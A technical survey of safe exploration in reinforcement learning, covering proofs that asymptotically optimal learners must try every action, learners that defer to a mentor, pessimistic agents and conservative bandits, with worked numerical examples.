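Cohen, Catt and Hutter's 2019 paper introduced Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner", which is strongly optimal over all computable environments if its lookahead stays bounded. Inq considers exploratory plans of every length. At each step, it takes the next action of a given plan with probability proportional to the information it expects from the plan, up to a cap of 1/(m²(m+1)) for a plan of m steps. For ten steps the cap is 1 in 1,100. Because Inq never commits to finishing a plan, it completes a particular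 ten-step plan with probability at most about 1 in 10^30, unless the plan contains actions that Inq would have taken for other reasons. The probability of exploring goes to zero because only a finite amount of information is available in total, but the proof does not bound how long this takes.

The 2011 theorem covers only deterministic learners, so it does not contradict the result for Inq, which randomises. A learner that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times on average in the first million steps and never stops exploring. But exploration at any given step becomes very unlikely, and a policy's value averages over the learner's random choices, so the gap from the optimal value can still go to zero. A deterministic learner either explores at a given step or does not, so this averaging cannot shrink its gap. Discounting does not explain the difference, because the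 theorem also applies to geometric discounting, although the proof for Inq requires a bounded lookahead. The result for Thompson sampling holds for any discount function, including the far-sighted one under which no deterministic learner can be weakly optimal.

### Learners that must try everything

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), Cohen, Catt and Hutter examine what these guarantees mean for a learner in a dangerous environment. They assume that the true environment contains no "heaven", meaning no course of action makes the learner's value approach the maximum of 1. The learner may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often, but not for nearly all of its lookahead.

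Under this assumption, they prove a "Try Everything" lemma. If a situation that a program can recognise comes up infinitely often, then with probability 1 a strongly optimal learner carries out each computable plan from that situation infinitely often.

Suppose the learner has given a patient a large overdose three times, with bad but survivable results, and never does so again, although it has the opportunity every day. Now imagine an environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth overdose and pays the maximum reward forever afterwards. This environment is computable and agrees with everything the learner has seen, so the learner must also be optimal there in the limit. A fourth overdose would always bring a value of 1 there, but the learner never gives it. It therefore sees the same results as in the true environment, where its value does not approach 1, and this contradicts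 strong optimality. The same argument works after any finite number of overdoses, so the learner must keep giving them.

Cohen and colleagues handle plans with several steps by induction on the plan's length. If the learner carries out all but the last step infinitely often, it is infinitely often one step away from the imagined reward, and the argument above applies to that last step. This holds even if the learner considers the imagined environment improbable, because asymptotic optimality requires success in every environment of the class.

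The main theorem states that, with probability 1, every event the learner might cause either happens or becomes inaccessible. An event is accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which a fixed plan would cause the event with at least some fixed positive probability. By the lemma, the learner carries out that plan infinitely often, so the event eventually happens with probability 1. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of causing the event, the chance of avoiding it is 37 percent after 100 attempts and about 0.004 percent after 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove the same result for weakly optimal learners when the situations take up a positive share of the learner's time.

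If the event is the learner's own destruction, the learner ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation. They deliberately leave the meaning of destruction open, so it could mean that all later rewards are zero, or that the learner's actions no longer affect what it observes. Theorists already knew that learners designed for sublinear regret in ergodic MDPs fall into traps if there are any. The new theorem is more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement.

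### What the theorem depends on

The no-heaven assumption excludes cases where the learner has nothing left to gain. In the mirrored environments, a patient who gets the right drug earns the maximum forever, so the learner can safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues mention that designers could give a learner near-maximal rewards forever and build it to recognise this, but that would amount to freezing its policy. They also state that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything whether or not the environment contains a heaven, so for those learners the conclusion does not depend on the assumption.

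The breadth of the class matters more, because the proof works only if the class includes environments that behave normally until some number of overdoses, whether four or four million, and then become perfect. A learner that knows each treatment has a fixed success rate can rule these out and stop testing after a finite number of patients. If a treatment kills one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 877 patients has about an 8 percent chance of causing a death. A learner that must allow for every computable environment will eventually cause one if it keeps getting the opportunity.

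A smaller class of environments gives no such protection when a single attempt does the damage. The example of the safe drug and the new drug has only two possible environments, and an asymptotically optimal learner is still certain to try the new drug. Narrowing the class protects the learner only if it rules out the environments in which the dangerous action is best.

The theorem is a result about the limit and does not give a time by which the disaster will occur. Suppose a learner tries a dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, and each attempt has a 1 percent chance of destroying it. Its chance of being destroyed is about 13 percent over the first million steps and reaches 50 percent only after roughly 10^30 steps. The theorem is a strong objection to asymptotic optimality as a design goal, but it does not predict whether a particular learner will be destroyed during its working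 life.

Incapacitation does not always make a learner less useful. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the word does not suit a chess program that cannot destroy itself. They are concerned with more general learners, which would lose many useful abilities if they lost every means of self-destruction. If a hospital lets a program choose only among approved doses, the program may be unable to kill anyone and still do its job well.

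### A Bayesian learner that stops exploring

This theorem changes the interpretation of AIXI's failure to keep exploring, which Cohen and colleagues illustrate with a small example. At each step, a learner can take a safe action that yields a reward of 0.5 or a risky one that yields either 0 or 1. The learner assigns probability ½ to the hypothesis that the risky action always yields 0. Otherwise, the risky action yields 0 before some step i and 1 from then on, with a prior probability of 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) for each i. The probability that it yields 1 from the start, at step 0, is therefore ¼. The discount factor is 0.9.

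If the learner always takes the safe action, its expected value is 0.5. If it tries the risky action once at step 0 and continues with it only if it pays, the expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875

The learner should therefore explore early on. But suppose it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every hypothesis in which the action pays by then, and the probability that it never pays rises to 102/103. Even if the action paid immediately under all the remaining hypotheses, another attempt would be worth at most

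(102/103) × 0.9 × 0.5 + 1/103 ≈ 0.455

which is less than 0.5, so the learner never tries again. The same calculation shows that one failure at any step from 9 onwards is enough to end exploration.

If the risky action starts to give higher rewards at step 150, the learner loses 0.5 per step forever and is not asymptotically optimal. The learner accepts this possibility because it has a probability below 1 percent and another attempt has a definite downside. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for AIXI to stop in this way. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, although he might have been missing a great deal.

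However, how well the learner acts depends on its prior. Leike shows that for any computable policy, AIXI can be given a prior that makes it follow that policy for as long as the policy's rewards stay above some minimum. With such a prior, a learner predicting the bits of a sequence could get only one in three right, which is worse than random guessing.

### The case for asymptotic optimality

This dependence on the prior is the main reason Leike defends asymptotic optimality. He compares it with the other standards proposed for general environments. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. In the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal, so the standard excludes none. Maximising expected reward under a prior is also a weak standard, because for every computable policy there is a prior under which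 it is nearly the best. PAC bounds and sublinear regret would be more informative, but no learner can achieve them without further assumptions. Leike concludes that asymptotic optimality is the only non-trivial standard that is both achievable and independent of a prior.

He also warns that asymptotic optimality gives a learner no reason to avoid traps, since all actions inside a trap are equally good. An asymptotically optimal learner even has to explore every trap, because there might be "hidden treasure" inside. In a class with unrecoverable environments, he writes, a learner either gets caught in a trap or is not asymptotically optimal. He adds that the standard ignores any finite number of steps, so a learner can be arbitrarily lazy for any finite time. He leaves open what a good standard for general environments would be.

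His argument shows how little a learner can guarantee without a prior, but it does not make asymptotic optimality a good goal where traps exist. In the mirrored environments, a learner can reliably avoid the harmful drug only if it has information favouring the right one before the first dose. A standard that ignores all prior information treats a doctor with good evidence the same as a doctor with none. The information could be a probability distribution over all computable environments, but it could also come from a mentor or from a policy already known to be safe.

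### Environments that allow recovery

The other way to get a useful guarantee is to assume that mistakes are not permanent. Leike and colleagues compare a learner that follows the worst possible policy until step t with one that follows the best policy until then. They call an environment recoverable if, when both act as well as possible after step t, the difference between their expected values goes to zero as t grows. In the mirrored environments, this difference stays at 1. Recoverability requires only that a good policy can repair the damage, whereas ergodicity requires the learner to return to its starting state whatever policy it follows.

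In a recoverable environment, every learner that is asymptotically optimal in mean has sublinear regret, so Thompson sampling does too. The proof requires discount weights that are positive and never increase, and a lookahead that grows more slowly than the learner's age. Neither this result nor the optimality guarantee it builds on gives a rate. The converse is false, since the doubling learner has sublinear regret but is not asymptotically optimal in mean.

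With geometric discounting, recoverability is a much stronger assumption than it appears. Suppose a mistreated patient always recovers fully after 50 days without reward. With γ = 0.99, those 50 days carry about 39 percent of the discount weight. This loss is the same however late the mistake comes, so the environment is not recoverable, even though it contains no trap. Leike and colleagues suggest weights of e^(−√t)/√t instead, which make the lookahead grow roughly as √t. A mistake on day 10,000 then loses about 22 percent of the achievable value, and one on day 1,000,000 loses about 2.5 percent. With a growing lookahead of this kind, every finite MDP in which some policy leads from any state to any other is recoverable.

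Without recoverability, even a learner that knows the environment perfectly can have linear regret if it discounts the future. Suppose a doctor must choose on the first day between a treatment that gives a reward of 1 a day for 100 days and nothing afterwards, and one that gives 0.6 a day forever. With γ = 0.99, the first treatment is worth 0.63 on the 0-to-1 scale and the second 0.6, so the doctor chooses the first. After 1,000 days the total reward is 100 instead of 600, and the regret grows by 0.6 with each further day.

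Recoverability is a plausible assumption for a program that chooses which advertisement to show, but not for one that chooses doses for a patient who might die. Cohen and colleagues warn that an algorithm designed for an environment without traps may fail catastrophically if there is a trap, whereas one designed for normally distributed noise often does only slightly worse when the noise has a different distribution.

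## Proofs of finite rates when the learner can ask a mentor

In the mirrored environments, a learner loses nothing if it can ask an experienced doctor which drug to give on the first day. A mentor is an outside adviser whose action the learner may request, and it supplies information that the learner can't safely gather for itself. But a learner that asks every day never becomes useful on its own, so a good theorem has to bound both the regret and the number of requests. An explicit bound of this kind appeared in 2019 for a short list of finite MDPs. For arbitrary computable environments, the first results were asymptotic, and a rate followed only in 2026.

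### A finite list of hypotheses

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) proves a regret bound for a learner that may meet traps and is never reset. The learner has a list of N hypotheses, one of which is true. Each hypothesis describes a finite-state MDP and how the mentor behaves in it. At every step, the learner either acts or delegates to the mentor. When it delegates, it sees the mentor's action and the state that follows.

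In every state, the mentor must avoid actions that lower the best achievable long-run reward, which keeps it out of traps, and must take a long-run optimal action with probability above some minimum p. A mentor can meet both conditions and still perform poorly. In a bandit, which has no traps, a mentor that picks one of two treatments by coin toss meets them for any p below ½. A learner that always delegated to this mentor would give half its patients the weaker treatment, so it has to do better than the mentor to achieve low regret.

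Kosoy's learner works in intervals of fixed length. At the start of each interval, it draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and starts following the best policy for it. Before each action, the learner checks all the hypotheses it still holds. If the mentor would never take the action under at least one of them, the action might lead into a trap, so the learner delegates to the mentor. Otherwise the action is safe, provided the true hypothesis is among them. The learner updates its beliefs after every step and permanently discards any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold η.

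In the mirrored environments, the learner has two hypotheses and draws one of them. The mentor would never give the drug that is best under that hypothesis if the other were true, so the learner delegates to the mentor. The mentor's choice rules out the false hypothesis, and the learner needs no more help.

With a higher threshold, the learner discards false hypotheses sooner and delegates less, but is more likely to discard the true one. The chance of that is at most ηN, or 1 percent for ten hypotheses and η = 0.001. Afterwards the learner may walk into a trap, so the regret bound has to include this risk. The length of the intervals also involves a trade-off. Short intervals make the learner switch policies often, and long ones keep it on a false hypothesis for longer. Kosoy balances these losses by letting η shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4) and the interval length grow as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). On the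 0-to-1 scale, the regret is then at most of order

(1 − γ)^(1/4)

and the number of delegations is of order (1 − γ)^(−1/4), except with a small probability that also shrinks as γ approaches 1. Halving the regret bound requires an effective horizon 16 times longer, for example 1,600 steps instead of 100, and doubles the number of delegations.

The constants are large because the regret bound grows roughly as N^(3/2). Suppose there are ten hypotheses and two actions, p is 0.1, and a repairable mistake loses about one step's reward. Even ignoring an unspecified constant, the bound falls below 1, the largest possible regret, only when the effective horizon exceeds 55 million steps. The designer also has to choose η and the interval length in advance, for one value of γ.

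### Learning from a mentor in any computable environment

Cohen and colleagues proposed a learner called Mentee in response to their theorem that asymptotically optimal learners end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee starts with a prior over all computable environments and another over the mentor's possible policies. Both priors must have finite entropy, so Mentee has only a finite amount to learn.

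At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn, about the environment and about the mentor, by letting the mentor act for one step, two steps and so on. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its current beliefs. For a treatment with an unknown success rate, the information expected from one more patient falls roughly as 1/n after n patients, so Mentee becomes less likely to defer.

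Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of deferring goes to zero. If it kept returning to some positive level, Mentee would keep gaining at least a minimum amount of information forever, which is impossible because the entropy is finite. They also prove that if Mentee's lookahead stays bounded, its value in the limit is at least as high as the mentor's. Mentee's predictions about the mentor's policy become accurate, so if that policy would earn more, Mentee eventually predicts this and changes its behaviour.

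The proof gives no time by which any of this happens. It also compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position, so Mentee still satisfies the guarantee once it is in a trap, because the mentor could do no better there. Cohen and colleagues say that only Mentee's exploration is safe, since it could still destroy itself through a wrong prediction while pursuing reward. For example, Mentee's formula caps its probability of deferring on the first day at about 64 percent, so in at least one of the two mirrored environments it gives the harmful drug with a probability of more than 17 percent.

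Cohen and colleagues also tested Mentee in a simulated 10 × 10 grid. Each cell was a trap with probability 0.2, and a trap gave a reward of −30 at every later step. Dispensers, placed at least five moves from the start, gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75, so one step in a trap cancelled the average reward from 40 steps at a dispenser. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random.

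Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than Thompson sampling, BayesExp, Inq and its own mentor. The asymptotically optimal learners explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on 6.7 ± 2.5 percent of steps. The experiment is evidence that a learner can outperform a safe but unskilled mentor, although the conditions favoured Mentee. Its priors covered the true contents of every cell and the mentor's true policy, and the mentor never made a mistake about a trap.

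### Why the total risk has to shrink

Kosoy's learner and Mentee rely on a list of hypotheses that includes the truth. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that needs no beliefs about the environment. In a medical example, patients arrive one at a time, each described by n numbers such as age and blood pressure. The learner either picks a treatment or asks the mentor, who has a fixed policy. The payoff of a treatment is the probability that it does not cause a catastrophe, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of treating all T patients without one. The learner never sees these payoffs and learns only from the mentor's answers. Regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's.

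Sublinear growth in total risk is too weak a goal for this problem. Suppose the learner's risks add up to √T over T patients. With a million patients, the average risk is 1 in 1,000 per patient, and this average goes to zero as T increases. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about e^(−1000). Even if the total never exceeded 1, that chance could be as low as about 37 percent. The total therefore has to go to zero as T increases. It can't fall during a run, because later caution does not undo earlier risks. A learner that expects more patients has to be more careful from the first one, so its settings depend on T.

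The learner also needs a reason to believe that the mentor's answer for one patient is informative about another. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume what they call local generalisation. Suppose the learner gives a patient the treatment that the mentor would choose for a different patient at distance d. The chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs by at most L × d, for some constant L, from the chance under the mentor's choice for the actual patient. With L = 1 and d = 0.01, the difference is at most one percentage point.

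The assumption rules out some abrupt changes in risk between similar cases. If a drug is certain to kill a patient whom the mentor would save, the mentor can't prescribe that drug to anyone within a distance of 1/L of that patient. A later paper by Plaut and others gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks, but if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description based on size alone violates the assumption. A better description would place the two cases far apart. The learner does not need to know L, but it must be able to measure the distance to the nearest relevant earlier case.

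Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be any policy that satisfies local generalisation, every learner whose share of requests goes to zero has worst-case regret that approaches 1, even if the mentor never causes a catastrophe.

Suppose a single number between 0 and 1 describes each patient, and divide this range into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two treatments is safe. The other's risk of catastrophe rises from zero at the edges of the section to 1 in 20,000 in the middle, averaging 1 in 40,000. Knowing which treatment is safe in one section doesn't help the learner predict which is safe in the next. A learner that asks the mentor 1,000 times learns about at most a tenth of the sections. Over a million patients spread evenly across the range, it has to guess for about 900,000 and gets half of them wrong.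 The risks from these mistakes add up to about 11, so the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000.

With a million sections instead of 10,000, the mistakes would be so mild that this chance would stay above 60 percent. In the proof, the number of sections therefore grows faster than the number of requests but more slowly than the number of patients.

### Mentors with learnable policies

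The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do no lasting harm. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of patients for whom the class contains a policy for every combination of treatments. The class of rules that give drug A to patients above some level of severity and drug B to everyone else has a VC dimension of 1, because no such rule gives drug A to the milder of two patients and drug B to the more severe one. In the example with sections, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

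For classes with finite VC dimension, Plaut, Zhu and Russell also require that patients' descriptions are not too concentrated in any small region. If patients can arrive in any order and with any descriptions, a stricter measure called the Littlestone dimension has to be finite, and it is infinite even for the class of severity rules.

The algorithm has two parts. The first gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class, asks the mentor at random times and lowers the weight of every policy whose choice differs from the mentor's. This limits how often the learner departs from what the mentor would do. The second looks for an earlier patient, within a set distance of the current one, for whom the mentor chose the proposed treatment. If there is none, the learner asks the mentor. By local generalisation, any mistake the learner still makes adds only a small risk. The total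 extra risk is at most the number of mistakes times the risk per mistake.

With the best balance between the two parts, the regret is at most of order

T^(−1/(2n+1))

and the number of requests is of order T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), up to logarithmic factors. For patients described by one number, a million patients would mean a regret of about 0.01 and 100,000 requests, ignoring constants and logarithms.

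### Three reductions to a reward guarantee

A learner can avoid catastrophe and still earn little reward, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether the same ideas could also guarantee reward. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, answered this for MDPs with traps and infinitely many states. They measure regret by comparing the learner with a mentor that starts from the same state but follows its own path. If the learner enters a trap, its regret therefore keeps growing for as long as the mentor would have kept earning reward.

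Their proof is a series of three reductions. Each one turns a guarantee for an easier problem into a guarantee for a harder one.

The proofs start from an ordinary prediction algorithm that sees the mentor's action at every step. If the mentor's policy belongs to the known class, the number of mistakes this algorithm makes in T steps grows only as log T. The first reduction runs the algorithm on about k randomly chosen steps and ignores the answers at all others. The number of mistakes over all T steps is then at most T/k times the number the algorithm would make in k steps. For example, if the learner asks on a tenth of the steps, the bound is ten times the number for k steps.

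The second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar situations. The learner takes the action the prediction algorithm recommends if the mentor has chosen that action in a nearby state, and otherwise asks the mentor. This turns a limit on the number of mistakes into a limit on the total risk.

The third reduction changes only the analysis. It splits the regret into the loss from being in worse states than the mentor and from taking worse actions in those states. Local generalisation now applies to the transition probabilities, so a mistake in a familiar state changes the probabilities of the next state only slightly. But the learner may then follow a worse path for all the remaining steps and lose up to T in reward. The regret is therefore at most about T times the total risk, which is sublinear because the total risk goes to zero as T increases. A constant total risk would give a useless bound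 proportional to T.

In one dimension with T = 1,000,000 steps and L = 1, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner makes k = T^(3/4), or about 31,600, random requests. It makes T/k, or about 32, mistakes. It treats a state as familiar if a suitable earlier case lies within T^(−1/2), or 0.001, so each mistake adds a risk of at most 0.001. The total risk is therefore at most about 0.032, and multiplying it by the million steps gives a regret of at most about 32,000, or 0.032 per step.

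For n dimensions, Plaut and colleagues get a regret and a number of requests that are both of order

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

up to logarithms. Applied to the problem of avoiding catastrophe alone, their method gives a total risk of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), which falls slightly more slowly than the 2024 bound. It needs fewer requests, however. For a million patients in one dimension, it requires about 31,600 instead of 100,000.

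The learner uses only the mentor's answers, not the rewards it receives, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will outperform the mentor. Kosoy's learner, by contrast, approaches the best policy even with a mediocre mentor.

### The cost of dimension

Dividing the regret bound by T gives an average regret of order T^(−1/(2n+2)). Halving it requires a run that is 2^(2n+2) times longer:

- 16 times longer for n = 1
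- 64 times longer for n = 2
- about 4.2 million times longer for n = 10

In one dimension, the bound is 0.1 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.05 after 160,000. In ten dimensions, it is still 0.53 after a million steps, and the learner may have asked the mentor on about half of them. The bound reaches 0.1 only after 10^22 steps. The theorem proves that learning is possible, but real patients usually have more than ten relevant characteristics, so the bound is too large to be useful to a hospital.

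The bound is so high because the learner has to collect answers throughout the space before most situations are familiar. If every point on a line of length 1 must be within about 0.1 of an earlier case, roughly ten cases are enough. In ten dimensions, the same spacing along each axis requires about ten billion cases.

Traps are apparently not the cause of this exponent. Plaut and colleagues note that Ortner and Ryabko got a regret bound with the same exponent in 2012 for infinite-state MDPs where every error is recoverable. Kosoy's bound has no such exponent because it assumes finitely many states and hypotheses. Plaut and colleagues suggest that giving the learner a set of recorded mentor decisions at the start could greatly reduce how often it asks for help, since it would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

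The algorithm has other practical limits. It has to measure distances perfectly and observe the full state, and it needs a finite approximation of the policy class, which takes a lot of computation to construct.

### Pessimism about anything new

In an arbitrary computable environment, there may be no useful measure of distance between situations. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter used a pessimistic agent instead. In the limit, it performs at least as well as its mentor. With a probability that its designers can make as high as they like, it also avoids causing any unprecedented event in a chosen complexity class. Nobody has to tell the agent which events are bad. But the result gives no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor.

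Such a rate is hard to prove because a learner's confidence that it will never receive a bad reward can grow more slowly than any computable function. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) avoids this problem by using predictions about the near future. Suppose the true environment has prior probability w and never gives a negative reward. At each step, the learner assigns some probability to getting a negative reward, or no reward at all, s steps later. The expected sum of these probabilities is at most s × ln(1/w), however long the learner runs. For w = 1/1,000 and s = 10, this bound is about 69.

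The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner's prior allows rewards as low as −L. Once the learner has learned to expect good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. It gives control to a mentor whenever its predicted value is −1 or lower. There may be several mentors, each with a fixed probability of being chosen for exploration.

The asymptotically optimal learners had to try everything because an untried action might lead to maximum reward forever. Ebtekar and Cohen use the same kind of imagined environment with the opposite reward. For any simple event that has not yet happened, the prior includes an environment that behaves normally until the event occurs and then pays −L forever. If this environment has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and L is 1,999, the value after the event is at most

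1 − 2,000/1,000 = −1

The learner acts on its own only when its best action has a predicted value above −1, so it will not choose an action that triggers the event.

The theorem applies to any event that a program can recognise. If the shortest such program has K bits, and L is at least 2^(K+C) for some constant C, the learner never triggers the event by its own choice before a mentor does. The protection weakens each time the event happens. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the learner's own choices cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

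The learner also follows the mentors at random times to find out what they can achieve. At step t, it picks a mentor at random with probability t^(−1/3) and follows it for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. With γ = 0.99, the learner at around step one million acts on its own for about 100 steps, then follows a mentor for about 230, so mentors are in control about 70 percent of the time. Their share doesn't fall to 10 percent until around step 50 billion.

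With this schedule, the sum of the squared gaps between the learner's value and that of the best mentor is, on average, at most of order

T^(2/3) × ln T

The best mentor here is the best among those the learner chooses with at least some fixed probability. For any fixed ε, the number of ε-errors against this baseline is at most of the same order as the sum of the squared gaps. The share of steps with an ε-error therefore goes to zero, although the number of such steps may grow without limit. The sum of the unsquared gaps may be larger, and the theorem bounds it only by the order of T^(5/6), up to logarithms.

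This comparison, like Mentee's, starts from the learner's current position, so a learner already in a trap could satisfy it. The safety theorem partly addresses this problem by showing that the learner will not be the first to enter any trap simple enough to describe.

Safety requires a large L, but increasing L weakens the reward bound. Each extra bit in an event's description doubles the L required for safety, and the bound on the squared gaps grows as L². For an event with a 20-bit description, L has to be about a million, even without the constant C. The reward bound is then uninformative until T exceeds 10^38.

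Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent is not computable and treats good and bad novelties alike. In a hospital, a cure that no mentor has tried would look as dangerous to the agent as a new poison. A more adventurous mentor could try it first, but only if the hospital had reason to trust that mentor.

### Unsafe, absent and costly mentors

All these safety guarantees depend on the mentor, but an unsafe mentor affects each one differently. Kosoy's learner treats an action as safe if the mentor might take it under every remaining hypothesis. If the mentor gives a fatal dose once in 1,000 requests and every remaining hypothesis allows for this, the learner treats that dose as safe and may give it while following a false hypothesis.

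The guarantee of Plaut, Zhu and Russell still holds when the mentor sometimes causes catastrophes, but it may be of little use. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe per patient has a 37 percent chance of treating 10,000 patients without one, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of treating 100,000 without one. A learner that has the same chances has zero regret. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use such a system if no mentor is almost always safe.

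Ebtekar and Cohen's theorem protects against an event only until a mentor triggers it, so one careless mentor among several can weaken that protection. Their agent also hands control to a mentor in unfamiliar situations, some of which its own earlier actions may have created. A mentor that would never have got into such a situation may not know how to get out of it.

If the mentor is absent, the impossibility result applies again. Even rare absences matter when the first decision is irreversible. Suppose that in the mirrored environments, a mentor is available for the first dose with probability 0.99 and the learner can't wait. The learner's expected regret is then 0.005 or more per day in at least one of the environments, so its total expected regret still grows linearly. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, considers a learner that may abstain when it has no mentor, but this requires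 doing nothing to be safe.

The burden of using a mentor depends on how fast the number of requests grows. The table leaves out constants and, except in the last column, logarithms. For Kosoy's result, "length of the run" means the effective horizon.

| Result | Baseline | Run needed to halve the bound on average loss | Growth of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kosoy | Best policy, from the start | 16 times longer | (1 − γ)^(−1/4) |
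| Cohen and colleagues (Mentee) | Mentor, from the current position | No rate | Probability per step goes to zero |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 1 | Mentor, from the start | 16 times longer | T^(3/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, n = 10 | Mentor, from the start | 4.2 million times longer | T^(21/22) |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Best mentor, from the current position | 64 times longer | T^(2/3) × log T |

If the number of requests grows more slowly than T, the average penalty per step still goes to zero when each request carries a fixed penalty, but this can take a long time. In the one-dimensional example with a million steps, suppose the penalty for each request equals ten steps' reward. The 31,600 requests then add an average penalty of 0.316 per step, ten times the bound on the average regret. Reducing it to 0.032 requires a run 10,000 times longer.

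A hospital could also make fewer random requests and accept more mistakes. In the bound of Plaut and colleagues, halving k roughly doubles the number of mistakes and therefore the total risk. This may be reasonable if a mistake costs a little money, but is much harder to justify if it could be fatal.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for a learner that has to pay an expert for each answer. The bound separates what the learner can estimate for free from what it learns by paying. The part for free estimates grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. The terms for estimating risk in the cases the learner pays to ask about depend on the number of answers it buys, and the main one grows roughly as the square root of that number. If the learner buys 10,000 answers in a million rounds, the square root of the number of answers is 100, while the square root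 of the number of rounds is 1,000.

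## Proofs and experiments with a known safe action or policy

A hospital with no mentor may still have an established treatment whose results it knows well. A learner can return to this treatment whenever an alternative looks too risky. It can explore more when the safe option exceeds the required standard by a wider margin, so this margin appears in most of the bounds.

### Building up a budget before exploring

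Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company that wants to test new content for its website but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any point. The current content is the default option, with an average reward of μ₀. If the company accepts a loss of at most a fraction α, the options it has chosen up to step t must satisfy

sum of their expected rewards ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

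at every t, not just at the end. Wu and colleagues call the difference between the two sides the budget.

Suppose an established treatment cures 50 percent of patients and α is 0.1. The hospital must achieve at least 45 expected cures per 100 patients. Each patient who gets the established treatment adds 0.05 to the budget. In the worst case, a new treatment cures no one, so each patient who gets it takes 0.45 from the budget. After nine patients on the established treatment, the hospital can therefore give the tenth patient any treatment.

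One simple method, BudgetFirst, uses the default until the budget covers the largest total loss that an ordinary bandit algorithm is likely to cause in the whole run. This multiplies the worst-case regret by a factor of the order of 1/(αμ₀), which is 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues' algorithm, Conservative UCB, explores much earlier. Like UCB1, it first selects the option with the highest upper confidence limit. It then makes a pessimistic estimate of the budget that would remain after using that option, based on the lower end of each confidence interval. If the budget could become negative, it uses the default instead.

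With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint at every step, and its regret for K new options over n steps is at most of the order of

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀)

where L is a logarithmic factor. The first term is the usual regret of UCB and the second is the price of the constraint. For one new treatment and a million patients, ignoring constants and logarithms, the two terms are 1,000 and 20, compared with 20,000 for BudgetFirst.

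The constants are large, however. If the new treatment cures 60 percent of patients and δ is 0.05, the explicit bound is about 10,700 lost cures in a million patients, compared with 100,000 if the new treatment is never tried. Halving α to 0.05 doubles the bound to about 21,300, because each patient on the established treatment then adds only half as much to the budget.

Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the second term. Any algorithm that satisfies the constraint on every problem must have regret of at least the order of K/(αμ₀) on some problem, even if it knows μ₀ and has to satisfy the constraint only at the last step. Not knowing μ₀ only raises the largest constant in the bound from 6 to 7. If rewards can change arbitrarily over time, the added regret grows as 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 instead of 20 in the example. Wu and colleagues do not know whether a better algorithm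 could reduce it.

They also ran simulations with a default option worth 0.5, one option worth 0.6 and three worth 0.4, averaging about 4,000 runs for each result. With α = 0.1, the average regret of Conservative UCB eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB. Unbalanced MOSS had lower regret, but it explored heavily at the start and violated the constraint during that period.

Later work applies the same constraint to other bandit problems. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) covers learners whose rewards depend on known features of each case, and points out that a long record with the default may reveal little about the alternatives. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) gives a general formulation and suggests using it in health care and investment.

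The constraint suits an investor better than a patient, because it applies only to the running total. After 10,000 patients on the established treatment, the budget is 500 cures. Without breaking the constraint, the hospital could then give about 1,100 patients a treatment that cures no one. Conservative UCB would normally detect the failures much sooner, but the patients who received the failed treatment would gain nothing from the earlier successes.

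### Expanding from a safe starting point

If the learner has to choose a number, such as a dose, it can set a minimum standard for every choice and move outwards from one it knows to be safe. Suppose a hospital knows that 20 mg of a drug has a success rate of 0.7 and does not want to use any dose with a rate below 0.5. It assumes that changing the dose by 1 mg changes the rate by at most 0.01. Under that assumption, every dose up to 40 mg has a rate of at least 0.5, so the hospital can try 40 mg. If the rate there is 0.65, the safe range extends by another 15 mg, to 55 mg.

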